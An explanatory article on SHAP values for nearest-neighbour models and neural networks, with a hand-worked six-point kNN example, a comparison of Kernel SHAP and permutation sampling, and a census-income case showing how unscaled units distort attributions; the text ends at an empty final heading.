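# SHAP values as feature importance for nearest-neighbour models and deep neural networks

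## Built-in relevance scores, and how Shapley values stand in for them

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for dividing a machine-learning model's prediction, such as a wage or the probability of a disease, among the model's input features. These features might be a person's age and years of schooling, or the brightness of each pixel in an image. For a given prediction, a feature's SHAP value measures how far that feature moved the output up or down from a baseline. Analysts often use SHAP when a model has no built-in relevance scores for its features. Two common examples are the k-nearest-neighbour model (kNN), which classifies a new case by a vote among the most similar training cases, and the deep neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of simple nonlinear units.

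### Scores that come with the model

Linear models and decision trees yield a number for every feature from their own fitted parts. Such a number is a built-in relevance score. A linear model predicts with a weighted sum,

$$f(x) = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d,$$

and the coefficient $w_j$ is the change in the output when feature $j$ rises by one unit and every other feature stays put. In scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, the developers of this popular Python library fit such a model to a 1985 US survey of 534 workers. The output is the base-10 logarithm of the hourly wage. Education has a coefficient of 0.055, so one more year of schooling raises the predicted wage by about 13%.

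A decision tree repeatedly splits the training cases, using one feature at a time, and favours splits that leave purer groups. For two classes with shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, a common measure of the mixture is the Gini impurity, $1 - p_1^2 - p_2^2$, which is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 for a pure group. A feature's score is the total impurity that its splits remove, with each split weighted by the share of training cases that reach it. A random forest is a collection of such trees, and a feature's score in the forest is the average of its scores in the trees.

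Both kinds of score have known faults. In the wage model, union membership has the largest raw coefficient (−0.117 for non-members), but only because membership runs from 0 to 1 while age runs over decades. Age, experience and education have the largest coefficients once the developers multiply each one by its feature's spread. Age's coefficient is negative, although older workers in the survey earn more, because age and experience rise together almost exactly. In the first five records, experience equals age minus schooling minus six. When the developers refit the model on different subsets of the data, the two coefficients switch signs, one positive whenever the other is negative, so the data don't determine how much of the effect to assign to each feature.

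The forest's score can fail more plainly, by ranking random numbers as important. Scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)* adds a column of random numbers to passenger records from the Titanic and trains a forest to predict survival. The impurity score put this column among the most important features. A column with a different value for every passenger offers many places to split, and the forest had overfitted its training set (accuracy 1.000, against 0.814 on held-out passengers), so some of those splits improved predictions only on the training set. Permutation importance, the common alternative, shuffles one feature's values in held-out data and measures how far accuracy falls. In this example, it scored both the random column and a second random feature close to zero. It works for any model, including kNN and neural networks, but it gives one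 number per feature for a whole dataset and can't explain a single prediction.

### Why nearest neighbours and deep networks have none

Suppose the labels $y_i$ are 0 or 1. For a new case $x$, a kNN classifier finds the set $N_k(x)$ of the $k$ closest training cases and returns their average label:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(x)} y_i .$$

Training a nearest-neighbour model consists of storing the data, with no attempt to build a general internal model (scikit-learn, *Nearest Neighbors*). The usual squared distance, $\sum_j (x_j - x_{ij})^2$, gives every feature the same weight, and training doesn't change that. If an analyst switches income from thousands of dollars to dollars, income will dominate the distance, but this comes from the choice of units and not from anything the model learned.

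The gradient of the output isn't a useful relevance score either. With $k = 5$, the output has only six possible values: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. A small change in a feature usually leaves the same five neighbours in place, so the output doesn't change. A larger change swaps one neighbour for another, and the output may jump by 0.2. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so using it would treat every feature as irrelevant to nearly every prediction.

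Despite kNN's reputation for transparency, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond single-model XAI* that anyone can follow its reasoning by distance and still not know which features mattered most to a given vote. They address this by comparing the new case's distances to each class, feature by feature, but this is a separate calculation that isn't part of the fitted model.

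Ang, Nambiar and colleagues (2021) ran into the same gap in an earlier medical study, *An Interpretable Intensive Care Unit Mortality Risk Calculator*. They trained five kinds of model to predict death within 28 days of leaving intensive care. They ranked features by coefficients for logistic regression, by Gini scores for a decision tree, and by Shapley values for a random forest and a neural network. They did not rank features for kNN. Because its distance used weights from the random forest, they assumed that the same features were influential in both models. That inference looks weak, because a weight in the distance controls how much a feature counts in the choice of neighbours, not how much the vote changes as a result.

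Neural networks have the opposite problem, because they contain far too many fitted numbers. A network with one layer of $H$ hidden units computes

$$f(x) = c + \sum_{h=1}^{H} v_h \max\Big(0,\; a_h + \sum_j w_{hj}x_j\Big).$$

With 32 hidden units, each feature has 32 first-layer weights, each leading to an output weight $v_h$. Large weights can cancel. If two units are identical except that their output weights are +1 and −1, a feature has no effect through the pair, however large its weights are. A unit also outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, so the relevance of $w_{hj}$ depends on the values of all the other features. A second layer of 32 units gives each feature 1,024 routes to the output.

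A network at least has a usable gradient, but it describes only the effect of very small changes in the input. For example, the single unit $f(x) = \max(0, 1 - x)$ has zero slope at $x = 2$, which suggests that $x$ is irrelevant. But the output would be 1 instead of 0 at $x = 0$, so the value of $x$ is the whole reason for the prediction.

### One prediction or all of them, the model or the world

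A linear model has one set of coefficients for every case. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of the SHAP paper, starts from the observation that complex models allow no such short summary, while their behaviour on one particular case is easier to describe. SHAP values accordingly begin with single predictions. Analysts who want importance overall usually take the mean absolute SHAP value,

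$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\phi_j(x^{(i)})\big|,$$

where $\phi_j(x^{(i)})$ is feature $j$'s SHAP value for case $i$. Without the absolute value, a feature that raises half the predictions and lowers the other half could average out to nothing. The averaging still hides a good deal. A feature that shifts 1% of predictions by 0.5 gets the same score, 0.005, as one that shifts every prediction by 0.005.

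A feature can also be important to a model without being important in the world. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) overfitted a neural network to a dataset whose features were unrelated to the class. Its accuracy was 0.5, no better than guessing. Their method still assigned contributions to the features, because the network had learned useless patterns. They consider this correct, since an explanation is meant to show what the model has learned, right or wrong. A large SHAP value is therefore not evidence that a feature causes the outcome, or even that it helps to predict it.

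### Coalitions and the Shapley formula

The natural way to measure a feature's contribution is to compare the model's output with and without it. A kNN model can't compute a distance with a coordinate missing, and an ordinary network needs a number at every input, so leaving a feature out has to mean replacing its value with another.

Three terms make this precise. A coalition $S$ is a set of features that the analyst treats as known, while the rest count as absent. Background data are the reference point or points $b^{(1)},\dots,b^{(m)}$ that supply values for the absent features. A value function $v(S)$ is the rule that gives the model's output for a coalition. The basic one keeps the known features at their values in $x$, fills in the rest from each background point in turn, and averages the outputs:

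$$v(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} f\big(x_S,\, b^{(r)}_{\bar S}\big),$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. With no features known, $v(\varnothing)$ is the average output over the background data. With all $d$ features known, $v(N)$ is the prediction $f(x)$ itself, $N$ being the full set of features.

Removing each feature once and noting the change can miss features that matter. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show this with the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if either input is 1. Hiding either input alone leaves the answer at 1, so one-at-a-time removal gives both inputs a contribution of zero, though together they fully determine the result.

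The Shapley value avoids this by considering every coalition that a feature could join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the feature's marginal contribution to the coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before feature $i$ when the $d$ features are added one by one in random order. With three features, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each of the two one-member coalitions has weight 1/6, and the two-member coalition has weight 1/3.

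In the OR example, let the background data be the four possible input pairs. Then $v(\varnothing) = 3/4$, because three of the four pairs give 1. Every other coalition has the value 1. The first input adds 1/4 if it joins the coalition first and 0 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1/8. The second input also gets 1/8, and the two values add up to the rise from 3/4 to 1.

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 for games in which players earn a joint payoff, as Hart recounts in *Shapley Value* (2008). Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to single predictions of any classifier. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought it together with several other explanation methods under the name SHAP. The random-order reading is close to the original one. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes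 a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

Lundberg and Lee single out the formula by three properties.

- **Local accuracy.** The base value $\phi_0 = v(\varnothing)$ and the features' attributions add up to the prediction $f(x)$. This holds because in any order the marginal contributions sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, and so does their average.
- **Missingness.** A feature that is already missing from the case under explanation gets an attribution of zero.
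- **Consistency.** Suppose one model replaces another, and feature $i$'s marginal contribution is at least as large in the new model for every coalition. Then its attribution can't go down.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that assign each feature one number and add the numbers up, only the Shapley value satisfies all three properties. The theorem assumes a value function and does not determine which one to use. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call that choice often the most consequential in the procedure. For example, suppose we explain the prediction of $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ at (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the only background point, each feature gets 1/2. With (1, 0) as the only background point, the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from the background. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases,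 and both attributions satisfy all three properties.

Linear models offer a useful check, since they already have a score to compare. Adding feature $j$ to any coalition changes the average output by the same amount, so the order makes no difference and the Shapley value is

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \bar b_j),$$

where $\bar b_j$ is the feature's mean in the background data. This shortcut is Linear SHAP. (Lundberg and Lee give the base value as the intercept $b$, which is right only if the features' weighted means cancel out, for example when every feature has mean zero; otherwise it is the prediction at the average input.) In the wage model, a worker with 16 years of schooling, against an average of 13, gets an attribution of about 0.16 for education on the logarithmic scale. Units no longer matter, because a change of units alters $w_j$ and $x_j - \bar b_j$ in opposite proportions. The instability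 of age and experience remains. If refitting flips the two coefficients, it flips the SHAP values as well.

### The two shortcuts

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the model's expected output given the known features, $E[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S]$, which is a more demanding value function than the basic one. Under that definition, the absent features should take values that are plausible alongside the known ones. The first approximation is that the usual software fills them in from the background data as if features were independent. In the wage survey, for example, one early record is a 19-year-old with one year of experience, and another is a 57-year-old with 42. If the software keeps the first worker's age and fills in the second's experience, the model has to predict a wage for a 19-year-old with 42 years of experience. No such person was in the training data, so the model's output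 may be arbitrary. Conditional value functions avoid these combinations, but they require an estimate of how the features depend on one another.

The second approximation concerns the number of coalitions. There are $2^d$ coalitions of $d$ features, so five features have 32 and twenty have 1,048,576. With 100 background points, explaining one prediction using all the coalitions of twenty features takes more than 100 million model evaluations. Most estimators therefore evaluate only some of the coalitions. Kernel SHAP does this for any model by fitting a weighted linear regression to the sampled coalitions. Deep SHAP, which is for neural networks, passes approximate contributions backwards through the layers instead of sampling coalitions.

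An analyst can reduce sampling error by running more evaluations. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who sampled random orders of the features, calculated that about 65,000 samples per feature would bring 99% of estimates within 0.01 of the true value in the worst case, however many features there are. In their experiments, around a thousand gave a fairly low error. More samples don't correct the first approximation, because they only bring the estimate closer to the answer for the value function in use, which still includes implausible workers.

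*Adaptive-CaRe* (Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues, 2026) compares a logistic regression with small neural networks of 32 hidden units. To get comparable importance scores, it takes the now common approach of using SHAP for every model, with Linear SHAP replacing the logistic regression's coefficients and Kernel SHAP scoring the networks. The background data for the networks are 10 cluster centres that summarise the training set. The paper averages the absolute SHAP values over 50 test cases and divides by the largest score, so each model's top feature scores 1. This scaling makes the rankings easy to compare, but it discards how far each model's output moved.

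One of their datasets is artificial, so the right answer is known. Two of its five features cause the outcome. A third is a consequence of it, like a fever that follows an infection. A fourth is closely correlated with the outcome in the training data but is pure noise in the test data, and the fifth is noise in both. Five features make only 32 coalitions, or 320 model evaluations per prediction with 10 background points, so there is no need to sample coalitions. The larger worry is that the method fills in missing features as if all features were independent. The third and fourth features nearly always have the same sign in training, and filling in one of them from a background point of the other class will often break that pattern.

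SHAP ranks the third and fourth features above the two real causes, both for the logistic regression and for a network trained with standard safeguards against overfitting. The models' drop in performance when the fourth feature becomes noise supports this ranking. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, falls from 0.99 in training to 0.76 for the logistic regression and 0.78 for the network on the test cases with the noise. The SHAP values come from those same test cases. The fourth feature still scores high because the models' outputs change with it, even though it carries no information about the outcome there.

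## A nearest-neighbour classifier with six training points, worked by hand

With three features and six training points, a kNN model is small enough for a reader to check every step of a SHAP calculation on paper. The model here uses $k = 3$, and its output is the share of positive points among the three nearest neighbours. Each neighbour in effect has one vote, so the output can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. These are the training points:

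| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | positive |
| B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | positive |
| C | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | positive |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | negative |
| E | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | negative |
| F | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | negative |

All three features range from 0 to 1, so none dominates the distance because of its units, as can easily happen in real data. We want to explain the output for the query (1, 1, 1). The background data are the single point (0, 0, 0), so an absent feature takes the value 0. The classifier outputs 1 for the query, whose nearest neighbours are A, B and C, and 0 for the background point, whose nearest neighbours are D, E and F. SHAP divides this difference of 1 among the three features.

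### Eight coalitions and their outputs

Take the coalition {1,3}. Features 1 and 3 keep their values from the query and feature 2 drops to 0, so the model's input is (1, 0, 1). The squared distance to A is

$$(1-0.9)^2 + (0-0.9)^2 + (1-0.2)^2 = 0.01 + 0.81 + 0.64 = 1.46.$$

The same sum gives 0.85 for B, 1.05 for C, 1.63 for D, 2.45 for E and 1.02 for F. The three nearest points are therefore B, F and C. Two of them are positive, so $v(\{1,3\}) = 2/3$. The other seven coalitions work the same way:

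| Coalition | Model input | Three nearest points (squared distance) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | D (0.03), F (0.82), E (0.85) | 0 |
| {1} | (1, 0, 0) | B (0.05), D (0.83), A (0.86) | 2/3 |
| {2} | (0, 1, 0) | E (0.05), D (0.83), A (0.86) | 1/3 |
| {3} | (0, 0, 1) | F (0.02), D (0.83), C (1.65) | 1/3 |
| {1,2} | (1, 1, 0) | A (0.06), B (0.65), E (0.65) | 2/3 |
| {1,3} | (1, 0, 1) | B (0.85), F (1.02), C (1.05) | 2/3 |
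| {2,3} | (0, 1, 1) | C (0.65), F (0.82), E (1.05) | 1/3 |
| all | (1, 1, 1) | C (0.05), A (0.66), B (1.45) | 1 |

A feature can change the neighbours without changing the vote. When feature 2 is added to feature 1, E replaces D among the three nearest neighbours, but both are negative, so the output stays at 2/3. The same swap happens when feature 2 is added to feature 3.

### The Shapley values

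Each Shapley value is a weighted average of four marginal contributions, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Feature 1 raises the output by 2/3 when it joins nothing, by 1/3 when it joins {2} or {3}, and by 2/3 when it joins {2,3}:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23 + \tfrac16\cdot\tfrac13 + \tfrac16\cdot\tfrac13 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23 = \tfrac59 .$$

Feature 2 adds 1/3 to the empty coalition, nothing to {1} or {3}, and 1/3 to {1,3}:

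$$\phi_2 = \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13 + \tfrac16\cdot 0 + \tfrac16\cdot 0 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13 = \tfrac29 .$$

Feature 3 has the same four contributions as feature 2, so $\phi_3 = 2/9$ as well. The three values add up to 1, as local accuracy requires.

Feature 1 gets the most credit, which makes sense because every positive point has a value of at least 0.8 on it and every negative point has at most 0.2. Feature 3 barely separates the classes, with values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9 for the positive points and 0.1, 0.0 and 0.9 for the negative ones, yet it gets as much credit as feature 2. It gets this credit because setting it to its background value of 0 moves the query away from C, and E replaces C among the three nearest points.

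An analyst could instead delete feature 3 from the distance. The nearest points to the query would then be A (0.02), C (0.04) and B (0.64), just ahead of E (0.65), and the output would stay at 1. This builds a new model for each coalition. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a catalogue of ways to leave features out, the original version of Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method also used a separate model for every set of features. With no features, the natural prediction is the share of positive points in the training set, 1/2. The Shapley values under this rule are 7/18, 1/18 and 1/18, which add up to the rise from 1/2 to 1. Feature 1 now gets 78% of the total, up from 56%. The earlier value of 5/9 measures how one fitted model responds when its inputs change, whereas 7/18 measures how predictions differ between models with and without feature 1.

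### Removing one feature at a time

A cheaper approach, often called occlusion, starts from the full prediction and removes each feature once:

$$a_i = v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

Removing one feature at a time needs only $d + 1$ model evaluations with a single background point. Here it gives features 1, 2 and 3 scores of 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which add up to 4/3, although the prediction rose by only 1. Removing feature 1 loses the votes of two positive neighbours, and removing feature 2 or feature 3 loses one each, so the three removals count four lost votes when there were only three positive votes.

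The double counting comes from an interaction. Once feature 1 is known, the output stays at 2/3 until features 2 and 3 are both known. Removing either one loses the last vote, so occlusion credits each with the whole vote. In the "1 OR 1" example, where either input was enough, the same method gave too little credit. Occlusion ranks the features correctly here, but an analyst with only those three numbers couldn't know that.

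### Kernel SHAP: the same values from a regression

Kernel SHAP gets to the Shapley values without averaging marginal contributions. It describes each coalition by a row of zeros and ones, with $z_i = 1$ if feature $i$ is known, and approximates the value function by a sum:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \phi_1z_1 + \dots + \phi_dz_d .$$

It then chooses the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared error over the coalitions,

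$$\sum_{S}\pi(S)\Big(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)} .$$

The weighting function $\pi$ is the Shapley kernel. Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights and all coalitions included, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. They mention in a footnote that they discovered a parallel result in econometrics while preparing the paper. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for R and Python, credits this 1988 result to Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau.

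For the empty coalition and the full one, the denominator of the kernel is zero and the weight is infinite. The fit has to match those two outputs exactly, which gives two constraints:

$$\phi_0 = v(\varnothing), \qquad \phi_0 + \sum_i\phi_i = v(N).$$

Lundberg and Lee use the constraints to eliminate two of the unknowns before fitting. A program can also replace infinity with a large number such as a million, as *shapr* mentions.

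In the six-point example, the kernel gives $2/(3\cdot1\cdot2) = 1/3$ for one-member coalitions and $2/(3\cdot2\cdot1) = 1/3$ for two-member ones. All six weights are equal, so they don't affect the answer and the problem becomes an ordinary least-squares fit. The constraints are $\phi_0 = 0$ and $\phi_1 + \phi_2 + \phi_3 = 1$, and the quantity to minimise is

$$(\phi_1-\tfrac23)^2 + (\phi_2-\tfrac13)^2 + (\phi_3-\tfrac13)^2 + (\phi_1+\phi_2-\tfrac23)^2 + (\phi_1+\phi_3-\tfrac23)^2 + (\phi_2+\phi_3-\tfrac13)^2 .$$

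Because the coefficients sum to 1, $\phi_1 + \phi_2$ equals $1 - \phi_3$, and the fourth term becomes $(\tfrac13 - \phi_3)^2$, which equals the third. Similarly, the fifth term equals the second, and the sixth equals the first. Minimising the squared error therefore means keeping $\phi_1$ close to 2/3 and the other two coefficients close to 1/3. Those targets add up to 4/3, which is 1/3 too much. The squared error is smallest when all three coefficients fall below their targets by the same amount, so we subtract 1/9 from each and get 5/9, 2/9 and 2/9.

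Geometrically, this projects (2/3, 1/3, 1/3) onto the plane of coefficients that sum to 1, where the closest point is (5/9, 2/9, 2/9). *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) also describes Shapley values in general as the result of a projection, from the value function onto the linear functions that meet the sum constraint.

For any model with three features, a feature's SHAP value is the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes last, plus a constant that is the same for all three features and gives the values the right total. With more features, coalitions of intermediate size also matter, though each one counts for less. With ten features, a one-member coalition has weight 1/10 and a five-member coalition has weight 1/700.

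The fitted sum doesn't reproduce the model. For {1,2} it gives 7/9, while the true output is 2/3, and it is also off by 1/9 for each of the other five intermediate coalitions. No sum of three separate contributions could match this classifier, because its features interact.

The choice of weights also decides which score comes out of the regression. *Explaining by Removing* proves that if only the full coalition and those missing one feature count, and the baseline is free, the same kind of fit returns the occlusion scores. Equal weights on all the coalitions give the Banzhaf value, another score from game theory, which averages a feature's marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition it could join. In the six-point example, the three sets of weights give:

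| Weights | Baseline $\phi_0$ | Features 1, 2, 3 | Fitted output for the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full coalition and those missing one feature | −1/3 | 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 |
| Equal weight on all eight | 1/12 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 | 11/12 |
| Shapley kernel | 0 | 5/9, 2/9, 2/9 | 1 |

The true outputs are 0 for the background point and 1 for the query. Occlusion can match the query only with a baseline of −1/3, but a share of neighbours can't be negative. The equal-weight fit gets both outputs wrong. The Shapley kernel gives the six intermediate coalitions equal weight here, so the last two rows differ only because of the two constraints.

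### What goes wrong with too few coalitions

Each additional feature doubles the number of coalitions, from 8 for three features to more than a billion for thirty. The SHAP documentation recommends full enumeration when fewer than about 15 features differ from the background. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20.

By default, the Kernel SHAP routine evaluates the model up to $2d + 2{,}048$ times per prediction, according to the SHAP documentation. With one background point, this covers every coalition if the model has at most 11 features, but only about two in a million if it has thirty. Since version 0.47, the default settings also select just ten features for the regression, so a thirty-feature model gets at least twenty attributions of zero unless the analyst changes the setting.

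Permutation sampling is the main alternative. It draws random orders of the features, adds the features one by one in each order, and averages the contributions. The six possible orders in the example give:

| Order | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3-2-1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1-3-2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2-3-1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2-1-3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
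| 3-1-2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The column averages are 5/9, 2/9 and 2/9. If an analyst samples only the order 1-2-3 and its reverse, 3-2-1, the estimates are 2/3, 0 and 1/3. Feature 2 appears irrelevant because it comes second in both orders, and it changes the output only when it comes first or last. Feature 3, which is equally important, is overestimated by 50%. The estimates still add up to 1, because the contributions in any single order do, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

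Running an order forwards and then backwards is what SHAP's permutation routine does. The SHAP documentation states that one such pair gives exact values if features interact at most two at a time, and Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, supply a proof. The six-point classifier doesn't meet this condition. The part of its output that only the three features together can account for is

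$$v(N) - v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1,3\}) - v(\{2,3\}) + v(\{1\}) + v(\{2\}) + v(\{3\}) - v(\varnothing) = \tfrac23 .$$

None of the three possible pairs of orders gives the right answer. Adding the reverse order doesn't help here because it repeats the forward order's contributions exactly. With ten random pairs, a default in one of the software's interfaces, the estimate for feature 2 would typically be off by about 0.05, and the true value is 0.22. Ten pairs would also take 80 model evaluations, while the exact answer needs only eight. Sampling is useful only when there are far too many coalitions to evaluate.

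A complicated interaction causes errors only for the features involved. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that if the value function splits into parts with no features in common, a single feature order assigns the right total to each part. In their five-feature example, one order and its reverse together gave exact values for two features that interact only with each other. The other three features interact in a more complicated way, and their errors were large, with one feature getting 1.48 instead of 0.60.

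Kernel SHAP can fail in the same way. Its sampled version draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to the kernel and fits the regression only to those. Suppose it draws {1}, {3}, {1,2} and {2,3}, the intermediate coalitions formed by adding features in the orders 1-2-3 and 3-2-1. The coefficients 2/3, 0 and 1/3 fit all four outputs exactly. The correct coefficients miss each output by 1/9, so a good fit to the sampled coalitions does not show that the attributions are accurate.

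If the draw contains only {1} and {2,3}, the regression has no unique solution, because it sets $\phi_1$ to 2/3 but doesn't determine the split between features 2 and 3. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, left open whether the estimator is unbiased, meaning right on average over repeated samples. Mayer and Wüthrich answer that, strictly speaking, it isn't, because draws like this one yield no single estimate to average.

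This kind of bias matters little in practice. Covert and Lee repeated the estimate 250 times for one prediction about census incomes and found that nearly all the error was random scatter. The scatter shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. They also recommend pairing each sampled coalition with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) prove in *PolySHAP* that this pairing gives the same estimates as a regression with a term for every pair of features. Later estimators also include terms for larger groups.

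### The 2017 comparison on two decision trees

Lundberg and Lee argued for Kernel SHAP partly on the grounds that it needs fewer model evaluations than permutation sampling. Fumagalli and colleagues explain that each evaluation in permutation sampling helps to estimate the SHAP values of at most two features. Kernel SHAP's regression uses every evaluation to estimate all the coefficients at once.

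Lundberg and Lee tested this on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its input features and one that used only 3 of 100. For each tree, they picked one input and one feature, then tracked the feature's estimated attribution as the number of model evaluations grew. They repeated the estimate 200 times at each sample size and plotted the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. They compared Kernel SHAP, permutation sampling with separate samples for each feature, and LIME, an earlier method that fits the same kind of linear approximation but with weights its designers chose by rule of thumb.

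Kernel SHAP gave more accurate estimates than permutation sampling for the same number of evaluations. LIME's estimates could differ considerably from the SHAP values. More evaluations are unlikely to close that gap, because LIME's weights lead to a different answer even when every coalition is included.

The experiment is narrow evidence for a general ranking of the methods, because it tests only one feature of one input in each tree. Kernel SHAP also used a lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, which suits a tree that ignores 97 of its 100 features. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that Kernel SHAP's advantage was greatest with such a penalty. Their version of permutation sampling was also wasteful, because it drew separate samples for each feature when one pass through an ordering could have provided a sample for every feature. The comparison no longer matters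 for decision trees, since the later TreeSHAP algorithm computes exact values from the structure of the tree.

For other models, the choice between permutation sampling and Kernel SHAP is less clear than the 2017 result suggests. Mayer and Wüthrich compared the paired versions of both methods on an artificial function of ten features. In permutation sampling, one forward-and-backward pass through an ordering of the features gave less scattered estimates than one pair of coalitions did in Kernel SHAP, but it took 20 evaluations instead of 2. For the same number of evaluations, Kernel SHAP's estimates were less scattered. Mayer and Wüthrich still lean towards permutation sampling because, unlike Kernel SHAP, it is guaranteed to give separate parts of a model their correct totals.

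## Census incomes: what SHAP shows about a real nearest-neighbour model

The SHAP developers publish a demonstration of Kernel SHAP on a kNN model. The model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using records from a 1994 US census database. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), the dataset's official page, lists 48,842 records and 14 features, including age, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours. Education appears as both a name and a number. SHAP's copy drops the name, which leaves 13 features.

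SHAP's *Census income classification with scikit-learn* trains a five-nearest-neighbour classifier on 80% of the records, with features in their original units. The background data are a single point, the median of each feature in the training set. It explains 1,000 held-out predictions, allowing 1,000 coalition samples for each.

Kernel SHAP leaves out any feature that has the same value in the query and the background, because that feature can't affect the prediction. All 13 features would give 8,192 coalitions, more than 1,000 samples can cover. But a person who matches the median on four features has nine left, which give 512 coalitions, and the routine can evaluate them all. Estimation error is therefore a minor concern here.

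The feature with the largest SHAP values is fnlwgt, short for "final weight", a survey weight that gives the number of people in the population a record represents. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000), which describes a closely related dataset, warns that analysts need such a weight to draw conclusions about the population but should not give it to a classifier.

The weight carries some demographic information, because the Census Bureau adjusts it to match population totals by age, sex, race and Hispanic origin. Similar people should therefore have similar weights, but only within a state, since each state has its own sampling rate, according to the notes in Hugging Face's *adult census income*. The model, however, compares weights across the whole country.

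### How a change of units takes over the model

In the copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, the weight runs from about 12,300 to 1.48 million. Age runs from 17 to 90, education from 1 to 16 and weekly hours from 1 to 99. Two people at opposite extremes on all three of these have a squared distance of

$$73^2 + 15^2 + 98^2 = 15{,}158$$

from those features. A difference of only 124 in the survey weight contributes more, since $124^2 = 15{,}376$. Age, education and hours can therefore affect the vote only by choosing among people whose weights almost coincide. Capital gains, which run up to $100,000, can compete with the weight, but most people have none.

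The six-point classifier from the previous section shows the same effect. Suppose we multiply feature 2 by ten everywhere, as if switching from centimetres to millimetres. The query becomes (1, 10, 1), and the background point stays at (0, 0, 0). When feature 2 is known, the nearest points are A, C and E, and the output is 2/3. When it is absent, they are B, D and F, and the output is 1/3. Features 1 and 3 never change which points are nearest, so the SHAP values are 0, 1/3 and 0. In the original units they were 5/9, 2/9 and 2/9.

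The prediction for the query also falls from 1 to 2/3, because E, a negative point, replaces B among the query's neighbours. Feature 1 separates the two classes perfectly, but its SHAP value of 0 is correct because the rescaled model does not use it for this query.

The census result is correct in the same sense. The model did choose neighbours largely by survey weight, and the SHAP values showed this. They could not show that it was a mistake, because recognising that required knowing what the weight was. If age had ranked first for the same reason, the ranking would have looked plausible, and an analyst might never have checked the units.

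### After standardising

The usual fix is to standardise each feature by subtracting its training-set mean and dividing by its training-set standard deviation. Changing a feature's units then makes no difference, because it multiplies the values and the standard deviation by the same factor. If we standardise the six points, all eight coalitions have their original outputs and the SHAP values are again 5/9, 2/9 and 2/9, whether or not feature 2 was multiplied by ten.

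When the SHAP developers retrained the census model on standardised data, marital status had the largest SHAP values on average, and the survey weight no longer dominated. More schooling now raised the predicted chance of a high income, whereas education's SHAP values had shown no trend with years of schooling in the model trained on raw data.

The demonstration no longer includes the survey weight, because the SHAP library now removes it from the dataset. In the current version, the developers create the problem on purpose by multiplying the occupation codes by 1,000. Occupation then dominates the SHAP values until they standardise the data, after which marital status ranks first again. This is a better test than the original because the developers know in advance which feature should dominate and why.

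Standardising gives every feature a similar spread, but doesn't always help. Scikit-learn's *Importance of Feature Scaling* fits a kNN classifier to two chemical measurements of wine, one with values up to about 1,000 and the other below 10, and gets completely different models with and without scaling. It also warns that scaling can make predictions worse by giving more influence to features with small values that are mostly noise. The census demonstration doesn't report accuracy for either model, so it doesn't establish how much the predictions improved.

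Standardising also leaves another problem of scale unsolved. A kNN model needs numbers, so SHAP's copy of the data codes categories such as marital status as integers. With alphabetical codes, for example, "divorced" is 0, "married" (living with a civilian spouse) is 2 and "widowed" is 6. The model treats a divorced person as much closer to a married person than to a widowed one. Standardising shrinks these gaps but keeps their proportions, so some of the importance of marital status may depend on the order of the codes. An analyst could check this by giving each category its own yes-or-no column and adding up the SHAP values of those columns.

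### Why the demonstration explains probabilities

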